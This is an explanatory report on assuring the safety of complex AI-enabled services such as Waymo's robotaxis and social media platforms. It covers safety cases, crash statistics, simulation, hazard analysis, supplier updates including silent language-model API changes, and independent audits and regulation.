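- **Evidence:** in 1,000 trials, the car heard the siren and cleared the way within 20 seconds whenever there was a free space within 50 metres.
- **Assumption:** there is always a free space within 50 metres.

On Saturdays, market stalls fill both kerbs for 400 metres. A car that enters the street just ahead of an ambulance cannot pull over until it reaches the end of the stalls, which takes 80 seconds at 5 metres per second. The evidence is still correct and the car works as designed, but the claim is false. More trials on streets with free spaces would not reveal the problem. A city official who read the assumption might see the problem at once, which is a good reason to write assumptions down and show them to people who know the streets.

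Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing is not enough because engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties they rely on. They want regulators to encourage arguments that cover these points for the deployed system, extending the "model cards" that developers use to document individual AI models.

A safety case can also be a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had a recently completed safety case. In his 2009 review of the accident, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and were looking for evidence to confirm this. To avoid the same mistake, a company needs someone whose job is to find flaws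 in its case.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover. As the National Academies describe it, developers document their design decisions, risk assessments, test procedures and safeguards, and support each claim with evidence and reasoning. The standard also calls for indicators that show whether a claim still holds once the product is in use. In the ambulance example, a company could count how often its cars take longer than 20 seconds to clear the way. But UL 4600 does not set a minimum level of safety, so two companies could follow it and accept different levels of risk.

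Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a version of its driving system is ready for public roads without a human driver. The goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and checks the evidence against them before release. The assessment covers the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations, so it extends beyond the driving software.

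Waymo published its method in 2023, and an outside firm has since audited how the company manages its safety case. Outsiders can use the method to judge how Waymo reasons, but they would need the evidence and assumptions for a particular release to judge whether the reasoning is right for that release. For example, a case that covered power cuts would need to state how many cars might request help at once and how many agents could answer.

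### How many miles are enough?

Road evidence seems more direct than an argument, but deaths are so rare that it takes a very long time to gather. Let F be the probability of a death in one mile of driving. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To be confident at level C that a fleet's death rate is no higher than F, this probability must be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

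n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F)

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, used this formula. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F = 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, C = 0.95 and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

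The formula applies only if nobody dies. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. Passing shows only that a fleet is probably no more deadly than human drivers, and it takes more miles to show that the fleet is even modestly safer.

Measuring the rate of less serious crashes takes far fewer miles because they are more common. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. About 800,000 miles without an injury crash would therefore give 95% confidence that a fleet's injury crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

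Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost RAND's figure, but this does not settle whether its cars are less deadly. Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries, and it says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. RAND's rate also covers all American roads, while Waymo's comparisons cover surface streets in a few cities. And many versions of the software drove those miles, so they are weaker evidence about the latest version.

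### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's newest comparison, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, shows much lower rates than its human baseline for every main outcome. The rates are crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

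This works out to about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, and about 180 injury crashes, compared with more than 1,000. The differences are much too large to be due to chance.

The comparison depends on how Waymo builds the human baseline. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, since busy districts tend to have more crashes per mile. Federal researchers estimate that drivers never report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo corrects for this when counting crashes with any injury. It doesn't correct for unreported crashes in the other two outcomes.

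Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts only its own cars and their miles, so the second rate is the fair one to compare with Waymo's.

The correction for unreported injuries is uncertain, but without it the baseline would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

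The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, reached a similar conclusion with its own method. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have had to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

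The reduction was 68% overall, 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property and looked at an earlier period. In the IIHS study too, the reduction was larger for injury crashes (81%) than for all crashes.

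IIHS was more critical of the federal data. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

There are other reasons to be cautious about Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human baseline also includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo partly addresses the age of the cars by comparing Waymo with human drivers in recent models. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

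Hubbard reported that nearly half of Waymo's California miles have no rider aboard, which could lower its injury rate because an empty car has no occupant to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments fell by about the same percentage as injury crashes, even though they do not depend on whether the car is empty. This is a good answer because empty seats could not explain that drop in airbag deployments.

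Waymo's crash rate excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. This makes the comparison fairer, since police reports also leave out vehicles that were not hit. But if a cyclist swerves around a stationary Waymo car and collides with a van, any injury is not counted. Waymo's cars sometimes stop in traffic, so this omission could matter.

### Simulation, staged release and monitoring

A company cannot wait for 275 million miles of evidence before releasing its first car. It can test dangerous situations in simulation without endangering anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

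But those crashes all came from human driving, so reconstructing them could not reveal a mistake that only a robotaxi makes, such as driving past a school bus because it treats the bus as an obstacle. The National Academies also warn of "sim-to-real shift", in which a model trained on simulated data does worse on real data. A related problem arises when rare situations become common, because a model with a low average error may still do badly on rare cases. A medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital may make more errors at a hospital for veterans. Similarly, dead traffic lights are usually rare but become common during a blackout.

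After simulation, companies usually release a change to a small share of cars or users first. This can catch frequent problems before they affect everyone, but it often misses rare ones. Suppose Waymo put new software in 5% of its California fleet for a week. At the fleet's recent pace, those cars would drive about 128,000 miles. If the new software doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, there would still be an 84% chance of no injury crash that week. Engineers therefore also need to track events that happen more often, such as hard braking.

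A small release can also miss problems that depend on scale, such as the queue for remote agents in a blackout, or on the season, since a car tested in July will meet few school buses. Similarly, a short trial of a social media feed can miss problems that build up over time. In the invented example of the teenager's feed, only about 11 of 100 videos would be sad on the third day, so a three-day trial would end long before the number reached 94.

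Monitoring a system in service covers the whole fleet under real conditions, but people are already exposed to the hazard by then. The National Academies consider such monitoring essential in an "open world", where new kinds of objects and vehicles keep appearing. Developers have to notice what is new, collect examples, retrain the model and test it again.

A self-driving car's own records miss some problems. If the software does not recognise a school bus's stop arm, the car may record an ordinary drive past a parked bus. It also cannot record that an ambulance arrived late because dispatchers were on hold. Companies therefore need reports from schools, emergency services and others outside the car.

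### When the overall crash figures are good

Some people would argue that Waymo's crash record makes further scrutiny unnecessary. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been involved in 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. It also cites RAND research that found that releasing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If scrutiny delayed Waymo's expansion by a year, some people would be hurt in crashes that its cars would have avoided.

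This is a strong argument against keeping the cars off the road until they are perfect, but a weaker one against scrutiny, because a rare danger can go unnoticed when the average is excellent. If a fault around school buses had caused five more injury crashes, Waymo's overall rate would have risen from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and the headline reduction would still have been 82%.

The average also combines very different results. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but 48% for rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. The figures do not show which vehicle was behind, so they do not prove that Waymo's cars drove badly, but they show where engineers could look for improvements.

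Harm can also be concentrated in a few hours, as in a major earthquake. A fleet that has never driven through one has no crash data from one, however many ordinary miles it has covered. Some harm, such as the ambulance's delay in the San Francisco blackout, doesn't involve a crash.

Scrutiny does not have to delay the service. Waymo kept its cars on the road while it corrected their behaviour around school buses, and a regulator can ask for a blackout simulation or an analysis of remote assistance without suspending a licence. If a hazard is serious enough to justify a restriction, it may be possible to limit the restriction to certain hours or streets, as the Austin school district requested.

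### Deciding when to stop

A practical objection to analysing whole systems is that there is always more to analyse. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. At the same ratio, a service with 500 control actions would have 8,000 scenarios. Analysts could also keep widening the system's boundary to include the electricity company, the school timetable and the weather.

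It is correct to object that no test can show when an analysis is complete. Language models may reduce the work, as the same paper proposes, but they can also lengthen the list people have to review.

Leveson and Thomas limit the analysis by drawing the system boundary around what designers can at least partly control and tracing every scenario back to a loss. A team can then deal with scenarios that could kill someone before those that would only make a passenger late. STPA does not estimate probabilities, because Leveson considers them unsuitable for software and human behaviour. If two scenarios could both lead to a death, the team needs other evidence, such as incident reports, to decide which to tackle first.

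Analysts still have to judge where to draw the boundary. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) identifies remote operation as an important source of unsafe control actions, but sets operators' errors aside to concentrate on conditions around the vehicle. This is reasonable in a research paper with a narrow purpose, but a robotaxi company that drew the same boundary would overlook the kind of wrong answer that an agent gave in Austin. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. They accept that STPA cannot guarantee a thorough analysis, but a written list makes omissions easier to challenge.

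A team can reasonably stop analyzing a system when another round no longer changes the design, the procedures or what the company monitors. It should start again when the service changes or when events contradict an assumption. For example, the failed hotline calls of June 2025 had already cast doubt on any assumption that San Francisco's dispatchers could quickly get a car moved.

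## Systems built from many suppliers whose parts keep changing

A hazard analysis goes out of date when a component changes. Robotaxi companies and social media platforms often do not control these changes because they buy many of their components from suppliers, which update them on their own schedules. Engineers call the company that puts the components together the integrator.

### Who supplies what

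Waymo builds more of its service than most integrators do, but it still depends on others.

| Component | Supplier | A change that could affect other components |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Carmakers such as Hyundai | New brake software alters the stopping distance |
| Sensors | Waymo designs them, using parts from other manufacturers | A new lens changes the colours in camera images |
| Computer chips | Chipmakers | A replacement chip runs the driving software more slowly |
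| Driving software and maps | Waymo | A new prediction method changes when a car gives way |
| Ride-hailing app | Waymo, or Uber in some cities | New pick-up points bring cars to a busier kerb |
| Remote assistance | Agents in the US and the Philippines | New training changes how agents understand a question |

The remote staff also depend on suppliers, because they receive camera images over mobile networks. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, an article on Senator Markey's investigation, notes that the delay between the cars and these staff varied widely among the seven companies. Each company decides for itself what length of delay is unsafe.

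A typical platform has a different set of suppliers.

| Component | Supplier | A change that could affect other components |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Cloud companies | A move to other servers delays the results of age checks |
| Models that label posts | AI developers | A new version labels more jokes as threats |
| Human moderation | Outsourcing firms | New staff apply the rule on self-harm more strictly |
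| Age checks | Specialist firms | A new version estimates ages differently |
| Advertising technology | Advertising exchanges | New signals steer ads to people who are awake late at night |

The suppliers can vary from one post to the next. A post in English might go straight to a classifier, while one in Tamil first goes to another company's translation model. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains that a company usually knows its direct suppliers, and perhaps their suppliers, but not the companies further along the chain. The paper calls this limit the "accountability horizon".

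In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to look beyond that limit. Starting with 36 developers of large AI models, they searched more than 13,000 articles, press releases and company blogs and found links among about 9,700 organisations. But private deals do not appear in such documents, and coverage is best around the large developers, so a platform could not rely on this map to find every company behind its age check.

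### How a more accurate component can weaken protection

Suppose a platform gives protective settings to every user whose estimated age is under 18. It buys the estimates from an age-check firm, whose software analyses a short video of the user's face. For one 16-year-old, the software calculates a likely age range of 15 to 21. It returns the bottom of the range, so the platform receives 15 and applies the protective settings.

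The platform cannot inspect this component. Its engineers see a number but not the model or the training data, and nobody has told them that the number is the bottom of a range. They can send in test videos and compare the answers with people's real ages, but they cannot find out how the software produces those answers. Cobbe and colleagues note that customers of AI services typically get a contract they cannot negotiate and no access to the provider's systems.

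The age-check firm does not know how its customers use the number, including that the platform uses it to silence notifications at night. The firm also sells to online wine shops, whose adult customers complain when the software puts their age below 18. Assessing risk requires knowing about both the component and its use, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no company knows enough about both.

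The firm responds to the wine shops by returning the middle of the range instead of the bottom. The new estimates are closer to people's real ages on average, so the update passes the firm's accuracy test with a better score. But the platform now receives 18 for the 16-year-old and removes the protective settings, although nobody there has changed any code. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that changes like this can undermine a regulated product's earlier validation, and that the manufacturer may have to reassess the product or notify the regulator.

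Responsibility for the mistake is split. The firm still delivers the average accuracy it promised in its contract. The platform's rule still works as its engineers wrote it, and the advertising exchange correctly treats the account as an adult's. Nobody had the job of checking that 16-year-olds still get the protective settings.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists reasons why a warning may never reach the company at the end of the chain. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise they have created a risk. The risk may also come from combining several suppliers' technologies and appear only in use. In the age-check example, the platform could have found the problem by creating test accounts with videos of 16-year-olds after every update and checking which settings those accounts received.

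### 144 changes a year

If a service has 12 suppliers and each updates its component once a month, the service changes 144 times a year, or about once every two and a half days. About 17 of those changes arrive during a six-week validation campaign. Every supplier makes at least one of them, so by the end all 12 components differ from the versions the testers started with.

Most updates are harmless, but if each of the 144 updates in a year has a 1% chance of breaking an assumption elsewhere in the service, the chance of at least one such break is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or 76%.

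The integrator can refuse all updates during the campaign and then install the 17 together. This gives the testers a stable system, but it may leave known security holes open for six weeks. Installing the updates together also makes faults harder to trace, because the cause could be any one of the 17 or any of the 17 × 16 ÷ 2 = 136 pairs.

### Language models that change while customers use them

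Many companies rent a language model instead of running their own. Their software sends requests to the provider's servers through an application programming interface (API). The provider can change the model or the software around it without the customer doing anything.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts an early study in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A human reader would hardly have noticed the marks, but software that ran the raw answer would have failed.

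Chishti and colleagues describe this as a drop without any version change, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study explicitly compared two different versions. The study is therefore good evidence that an upgrade can break a customer's software, but not that OpenAI secretly changed a fixed version.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider, for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to various first words of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged a change only when the averages shifted far more than usual.

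The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

Some of the changes may not have mattered to customers. In one case, only the text attached to the probabilities changed, which was probably superficial. The method also works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, and 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies and costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best method of that kind.

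A provider can also degrade its service by accident. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a fault introduced on 5 August 2025 sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, engineers changed how they spread the load across servers, and the fault began to affect more requests, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August (InfoQ, 2025). Two other faults overlapped with it, so customers' complaints did not point to a single cause.

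In April 2026, Anthropic told its models to keep their answers short, after weeks of internal tests had shown no decline in quality. InfoQ (2026) reports that broader tests later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

### From a small update to millions of crashed computers

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs deep inside Windows so that it can detect attacks early. On 19 July 2024, a small update to Falcon crashed millions of computers around the world, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces how it happened:

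1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon that could use a new type of detection rule. The definition of this type listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.
2. The testers put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The program therefore never had to read a 21st input, and the tests passed. The first few sets of rules sent to customers also had a wildcard there and worked normally.
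3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field.
4. A checking program approved both rules because it relied on the definition with 21 inputs.
5. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the missing input, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had not released the rules in stages. If it had first sent them to 1% of the 8.5 million computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have stopped the update before it reached the rest.

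Microsoft's certification programme tests every new version of CrowdStrike's Falcon, but only with the rule files available at the time, so it could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote five months later. Customers could not protect themselves either, because CrowdStrike did not let them choose when and where to install these files until after the outage. A hospital that ran Falcon on both its main computers and its backups could have lost both at once.

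CrowdStrike has since added a check that the number of inputs matches, a safeguard against reading past the end of the list, and tests that put a specific value in every field. Any one of these would have prevented this outage. The company now also releases rules in stages.

### Writing down what a component needs

The car industry has a procedure for suppliers that do not know which vehicle their component will end up in. ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in cars' electrical and electronic systems, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a certain use, works out safety requirements for that use, and documents its assumptions. The integrator then has to check that every assumption holds in its vehicle. If one does not, the component or the vehicle has to change.

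Suppose a brake supplier assumes the driving computer will send a command at least every 100 milliseconds, and designs the brakes to release if none arrives. The integrator's new driving software pauses for 150 milliseconds whenever it restarts a camera. An engineer who has both numbers can see the conflict before any road test, but an integrator who doesn't have the supplier's document might not discover it until a car's brakes release at a junction.

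The procedure has the same weakness as contracts in assume-guarantee reasoning, because engineers can check only the assumptions somebody has written down. Integrators may also switch off a supplied safety function, as Uber did with the automatic emergency braking of the Volvo that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Even the supplier of a learned component may not know what the component depends on. The National Academies cite a system for distinguishing bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Its developers could not have listed "bears appear in snow" as an assumption before discovering it.

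A bill of materials is an inventory that records the name, version and supplier of each component in a software system. When a supplier announces a fault, the integrator can look up which of its own products are affected. But suppliers often disclose little about the components they themselves depend on, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). A list of components also does not show how they interact. A social media platform's inventory would be more useful if it recorded that notifications, advertising and the feed all rely on the same estimate of a user's age.

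### Keeping a version fixed

Customers can also request a specific version of a model and keep using it, which engineers call version pinning. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined this practice at nine model developers. All nine offer versioned names, but none lets outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one in the published safety tests.

Some model names are meant to refer to different versions over time. Over 19 months, DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat". Even when the model is fixed, other parts of the service can differ between providers. Microsoft's Azure, by default, applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not apply.

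Verification is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so customers can check that they are still getting the exact version they tested. Abraham and Bucknall could use only public information, and a single person scored the providers. Their results show that outsiders cannot confirm which model they are using, but they do not show that providers often swap models.

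An integrator that pins a component to an old version keeps that version's faults. When the provider withdraws the version, the integrator has to accept one large change on the provider's schedule instead of several small ones on its own.

### Deciding what to test again

Engineers can save time with change-impact analysis, in which they trace which other components and safety claims depend on whatever has changed and repeat only the relevant tests. Twelve components form 66 pairs, but an update to one component directly involves only 11 of those pairs. In the age-check example, engineers would trace the effects of the estimated age on the protective settings and the advertising.

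The analysis is only as good as the integrator's record of these connections and the supplier's description of the update. If the age-check firm announced "improved accuracy", the platform might see no reason to test the settings again. It is therefore useful to compare the old and new versions directly. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure:

D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome)

D is the share of requests for which the two versions choose different outcomes. Suppose a platform runs both versions of a moderation model on 10,000 stored posts. The new version removes 100 posts that the old one kept, and keeps 100 that the old one removed. The number of removals stays the same, but D is 200 ÷ 10,000 = 2%, and the moderators know which 200 posts to review. If the new version of a chatbot wrongly answers a medical question that the old one answered correctly, D does not count the change, because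 both versions chose the same type of outcome, which was to answer. *RADE* therefore recommends also checking whether the answers are correct.

Chishti and colleagues suggest that customers write down requirements for each kind of risk, test them separately, and install an update only if it meets all of them. In their small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, code for logins and databases stayed fairly stable, but the models made more mistakes when they had to produce data in a strict format.

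The same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in the next, so a single new failure is weak evidence that a model has changed. Engineers have to repeat each test several times. Customers can use these tests to refuse an upgrade, but not to stop a change that the provider has already made without changing the model's name. For those changes, they need a fallback, such as a second model or a human reviewer.

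Releasing updates in stages slows urgent repairs. CrowdStrike's customers want new detection rules quickly because attacks continue during a rollout. In a robotaxi fleet, the same remote agents also have to support cars with old and new software during a staged update, so the agents' screens and instructions have to work with both versions.

### UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to take some of these precautions. Before a software update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive it, confirm that it is compatible with them, and find out which other systems depend on the updated one. It must also assess whether the update affects anything the authorities approved. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or to a safe state. Authorities certify the manufacturer's procedures for at most three years at a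 time.

The EU has applied the regulation to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply it, so it does not govern Waymo's American fleet. It also covers only software in the vehicle, so a company could redesign the remote agents' screens or halve the number of agents without triggering these checks.

The regulation covers updates like the software release that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses. But the analysis it requires would have caught the fault only if an engineer had realised how the new predictions would affect the older feature for giving way.

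### Suppliers' duties under the EU AI Act

Article 25 of the EU AI Act divides responsibility for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act's main duties fall on the provider, normally the company that developed the system or had it developed. Another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives an AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then give the new one the necessary information and assistance, unless it had clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

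Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access they will give. Many free and open-source components are exempt.

Cobbe and colleagues criticised an earlier draft of the Act because it could make a customer responsible for a model the customer could not inspect or retrain, while placing no obligations on the developer. The duties to cooperate partly address this criticism. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that being recorded as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control.

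Companies still have to decide which updates count as substantial modifications. Abraham and Bucknall find the guidance unclear for changes to filters, instructions or the routing of requests, because the European Commission's numerical threshold is based on computing power and mainly concerns further training of models. They propose requiring a new safety evaluation after a large change in abilities or refusals, updated documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and a public log entry after a change to a filter or similar component.

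Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Even then, Article 25 will do little for robotaxis and social media feeds. It does not directly apply to cars, which fall under separate EU vehicle law, and Annex III does not list social media recommender systems.

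The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective software and components liable without proof of negligence, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. This gives suppliers a financial reason to prevent harm. But an injured person still has to show that a product was defective, which may be difficult if every component met its specification and the harm came from combining them.

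### Would it help if one company built everything?

A company that builds everything itself can inspect every component, schedule the updates and order two teams to resolve a conflict. Waymo's engineers identified the cause of the school bus fault within weeks of the first incident, and owning both pieces of software must have helped.

The measurements of hosted models also support this view. Chauvin and colleagues monitored endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, which served their own models, for a combined 9.8 years and found one suspected change, or 0.1 per endpoint per year. They found 36 suspected changes in a combined 33 years at seven companies that hosted other developers' models, or 1.1 per endpoint per year. However, the comparison covers only ten companies, and hosting companies may change their software more often for other reasons, such as cutting costs.

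The same problem occurs when a company builds everything in-house. The 21 inputs, the 20 inputs and the checking program all belonged to CrowdStrike. Anthropic's own engineers made the load-balancing change that enlarged its fault. X gets its chatbot, Grok, from its sister company xAI, yet three times in 2025 X's users received a version with altered instructions. Chauvin and colleagues report that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

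No company builds every part of its system itself. Cobbe and colleagues point out that even the largest AI providers often pay other firms to label their training data. Waymo buys its vehicles and depends on mobile networks and city electricity supplies.

Outside suppliers can also have more experience than an in-house team. A company that has sold brakes for millions of cars has probably seen failures that a robotaxi company with 4,000 cars has not. An integrator can keep this advantage and gain some of the control it would have over an in-house team by writing contracts that require suppliers to give notice of every change, keep the old version available while the integrator tests the new one, and hand over their records after an incident.

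## Independent audits and regulators

A robotaxi company or a platform can use contracts to get the information it needs from its suppliers, but passengers, cyclists and parents have no such contracts and depend on someone outside the company to check the complete service. Independent oversight is scrutiny by people who do not depend on the organisation they examine for their pay, their access, or their power to publish or act. Most examiners are independent in only some of these respects.

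### Six tests of independence

In *Independence and Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman imagines an assessor who must decide whether a robotaxi is safe enough for public roads. The assessor works for the head of engineering, who will earn a huge bonus if the launch is on time and has promised to fire anyone who refuses to sign off. Even without threats, an assessor has a reason to approve the robotaxi if their stock options become worthless when the launch slips.

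ISO 26262, the standard on faults in cars' electronics, sets levels of independence for reviewers. The lowest levels only require someone other than the author, while the highest requires someone from another department, which may still report to the same chief executive. Koopman prefers to define independence by incentives, so that reviewers must be technically competent and have no substantial reason to favour a particular answer. UL 4600, the safety case standard, also requires them to disclose conflicts of interest and to have taken no part in the development, so a consultant who helps a company prepare for an assessment can't also carry it out.

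Outsiders can usually find out who chose and paid an examiner and what the examiner was free to do, even though they cannot measure the examiner's incentives directly.

| | Internal review board | Paid auditor | Regulator | Outside researchers | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | The company | Usually the company | Government, under a law | The researchers themselves | Meta at first, now mainly the Board and its trustees |
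| Who pays? | The company | Usually the company | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | Universities, charities, sometimes companies | A trust that Meta funds |
| What may the examiner see? | Whatever managers allow | What the contract or law provides | Whatever the law lets it demand | Mostly public data | Case files and Meta's answers |
| Who sets the criteria? | The company | Industry bodies or lawmakers | Lawmakers and the regulator | The researchers | Meta's rules, read alongside human rights law |
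| Who may publish? | The company | Usually the company | The regulator, within secrecy rules | The researchers | The Board |
| Who can compel change? | Managers | Not the auditor | The regulator or a court | Nobody | The Board, but only for individual posts |

Outside researchers are largely free to choose what they study and publish what they find, but they have the least access to the system. Regulators have the most power to compel change, though they may not use it. Koopman suggests asking whether a company's advisory board can block a release until the company has dealt with the board's concerns.

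The Oversight Board, which Meta set up in 2020, is unusual because it can overrule the company that funds it. If it decides that Meta wrongly removed a post, Meta has to restore it. But its policy recommendations are not binding. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its US fact-checking programme. The Board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, but could not reverse them. Its power over individual posts is also poorly suited to problems with a whole feed. In the invented example of the teenager whose feed fills with sad videos, every video follows the rules, so the Board could approve all of them.

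Payment is less likely to bias auditors if the company they audit does not control it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired their own auditors to measure pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

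The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from payment alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a platform's effect on teenagers. Still, the experiment is good evidence that auditors can report different results when someone other than the company being audited chooses and pays them.

### Shneiderman's layers of oversight

In *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes 15 recommendations that spread oversight across three levels. Engineering teams would keep audit trails and test their software. Their organisation would build a safety culture, with internal review boards and reports of failures and near misses. Regulators, auditing firms, insurers, civil society groups and professional bodies would provide independent oversight from outside the organisation. In 2016, he had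 argued for such outside scrutiny when a company plans a major system, while the system runs, and after a disaster.

One layer of oversight can catch problems that another misses. A team's own tests might reveal that an agent misunderstands a question, while an insurer might notice that claims are rising in one city. But, like backup components, several layers can fail at once from a shared cause.

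Suppose three examiners each miss 20% of serious hazards. If they miss them independently, the share that all three miss is only 0.2³, or 0.8%. But suppose all three rely on the company's description of the service, and that description leaves out 5% of the hazards. The share that all three miss then rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%. Adding a fourth examiner who reads the same description would hardly help. Giving one of the three a different source, such as the fire department's records or test accounts on the working app, would help more.

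### TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes. For the safety case programme, the auditors read Waymo's policies on how staff make claims, find evidence and manage the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. For remote assistance, the auditors reviewed how Waymo trains its agents and spent several days watching operations on site.

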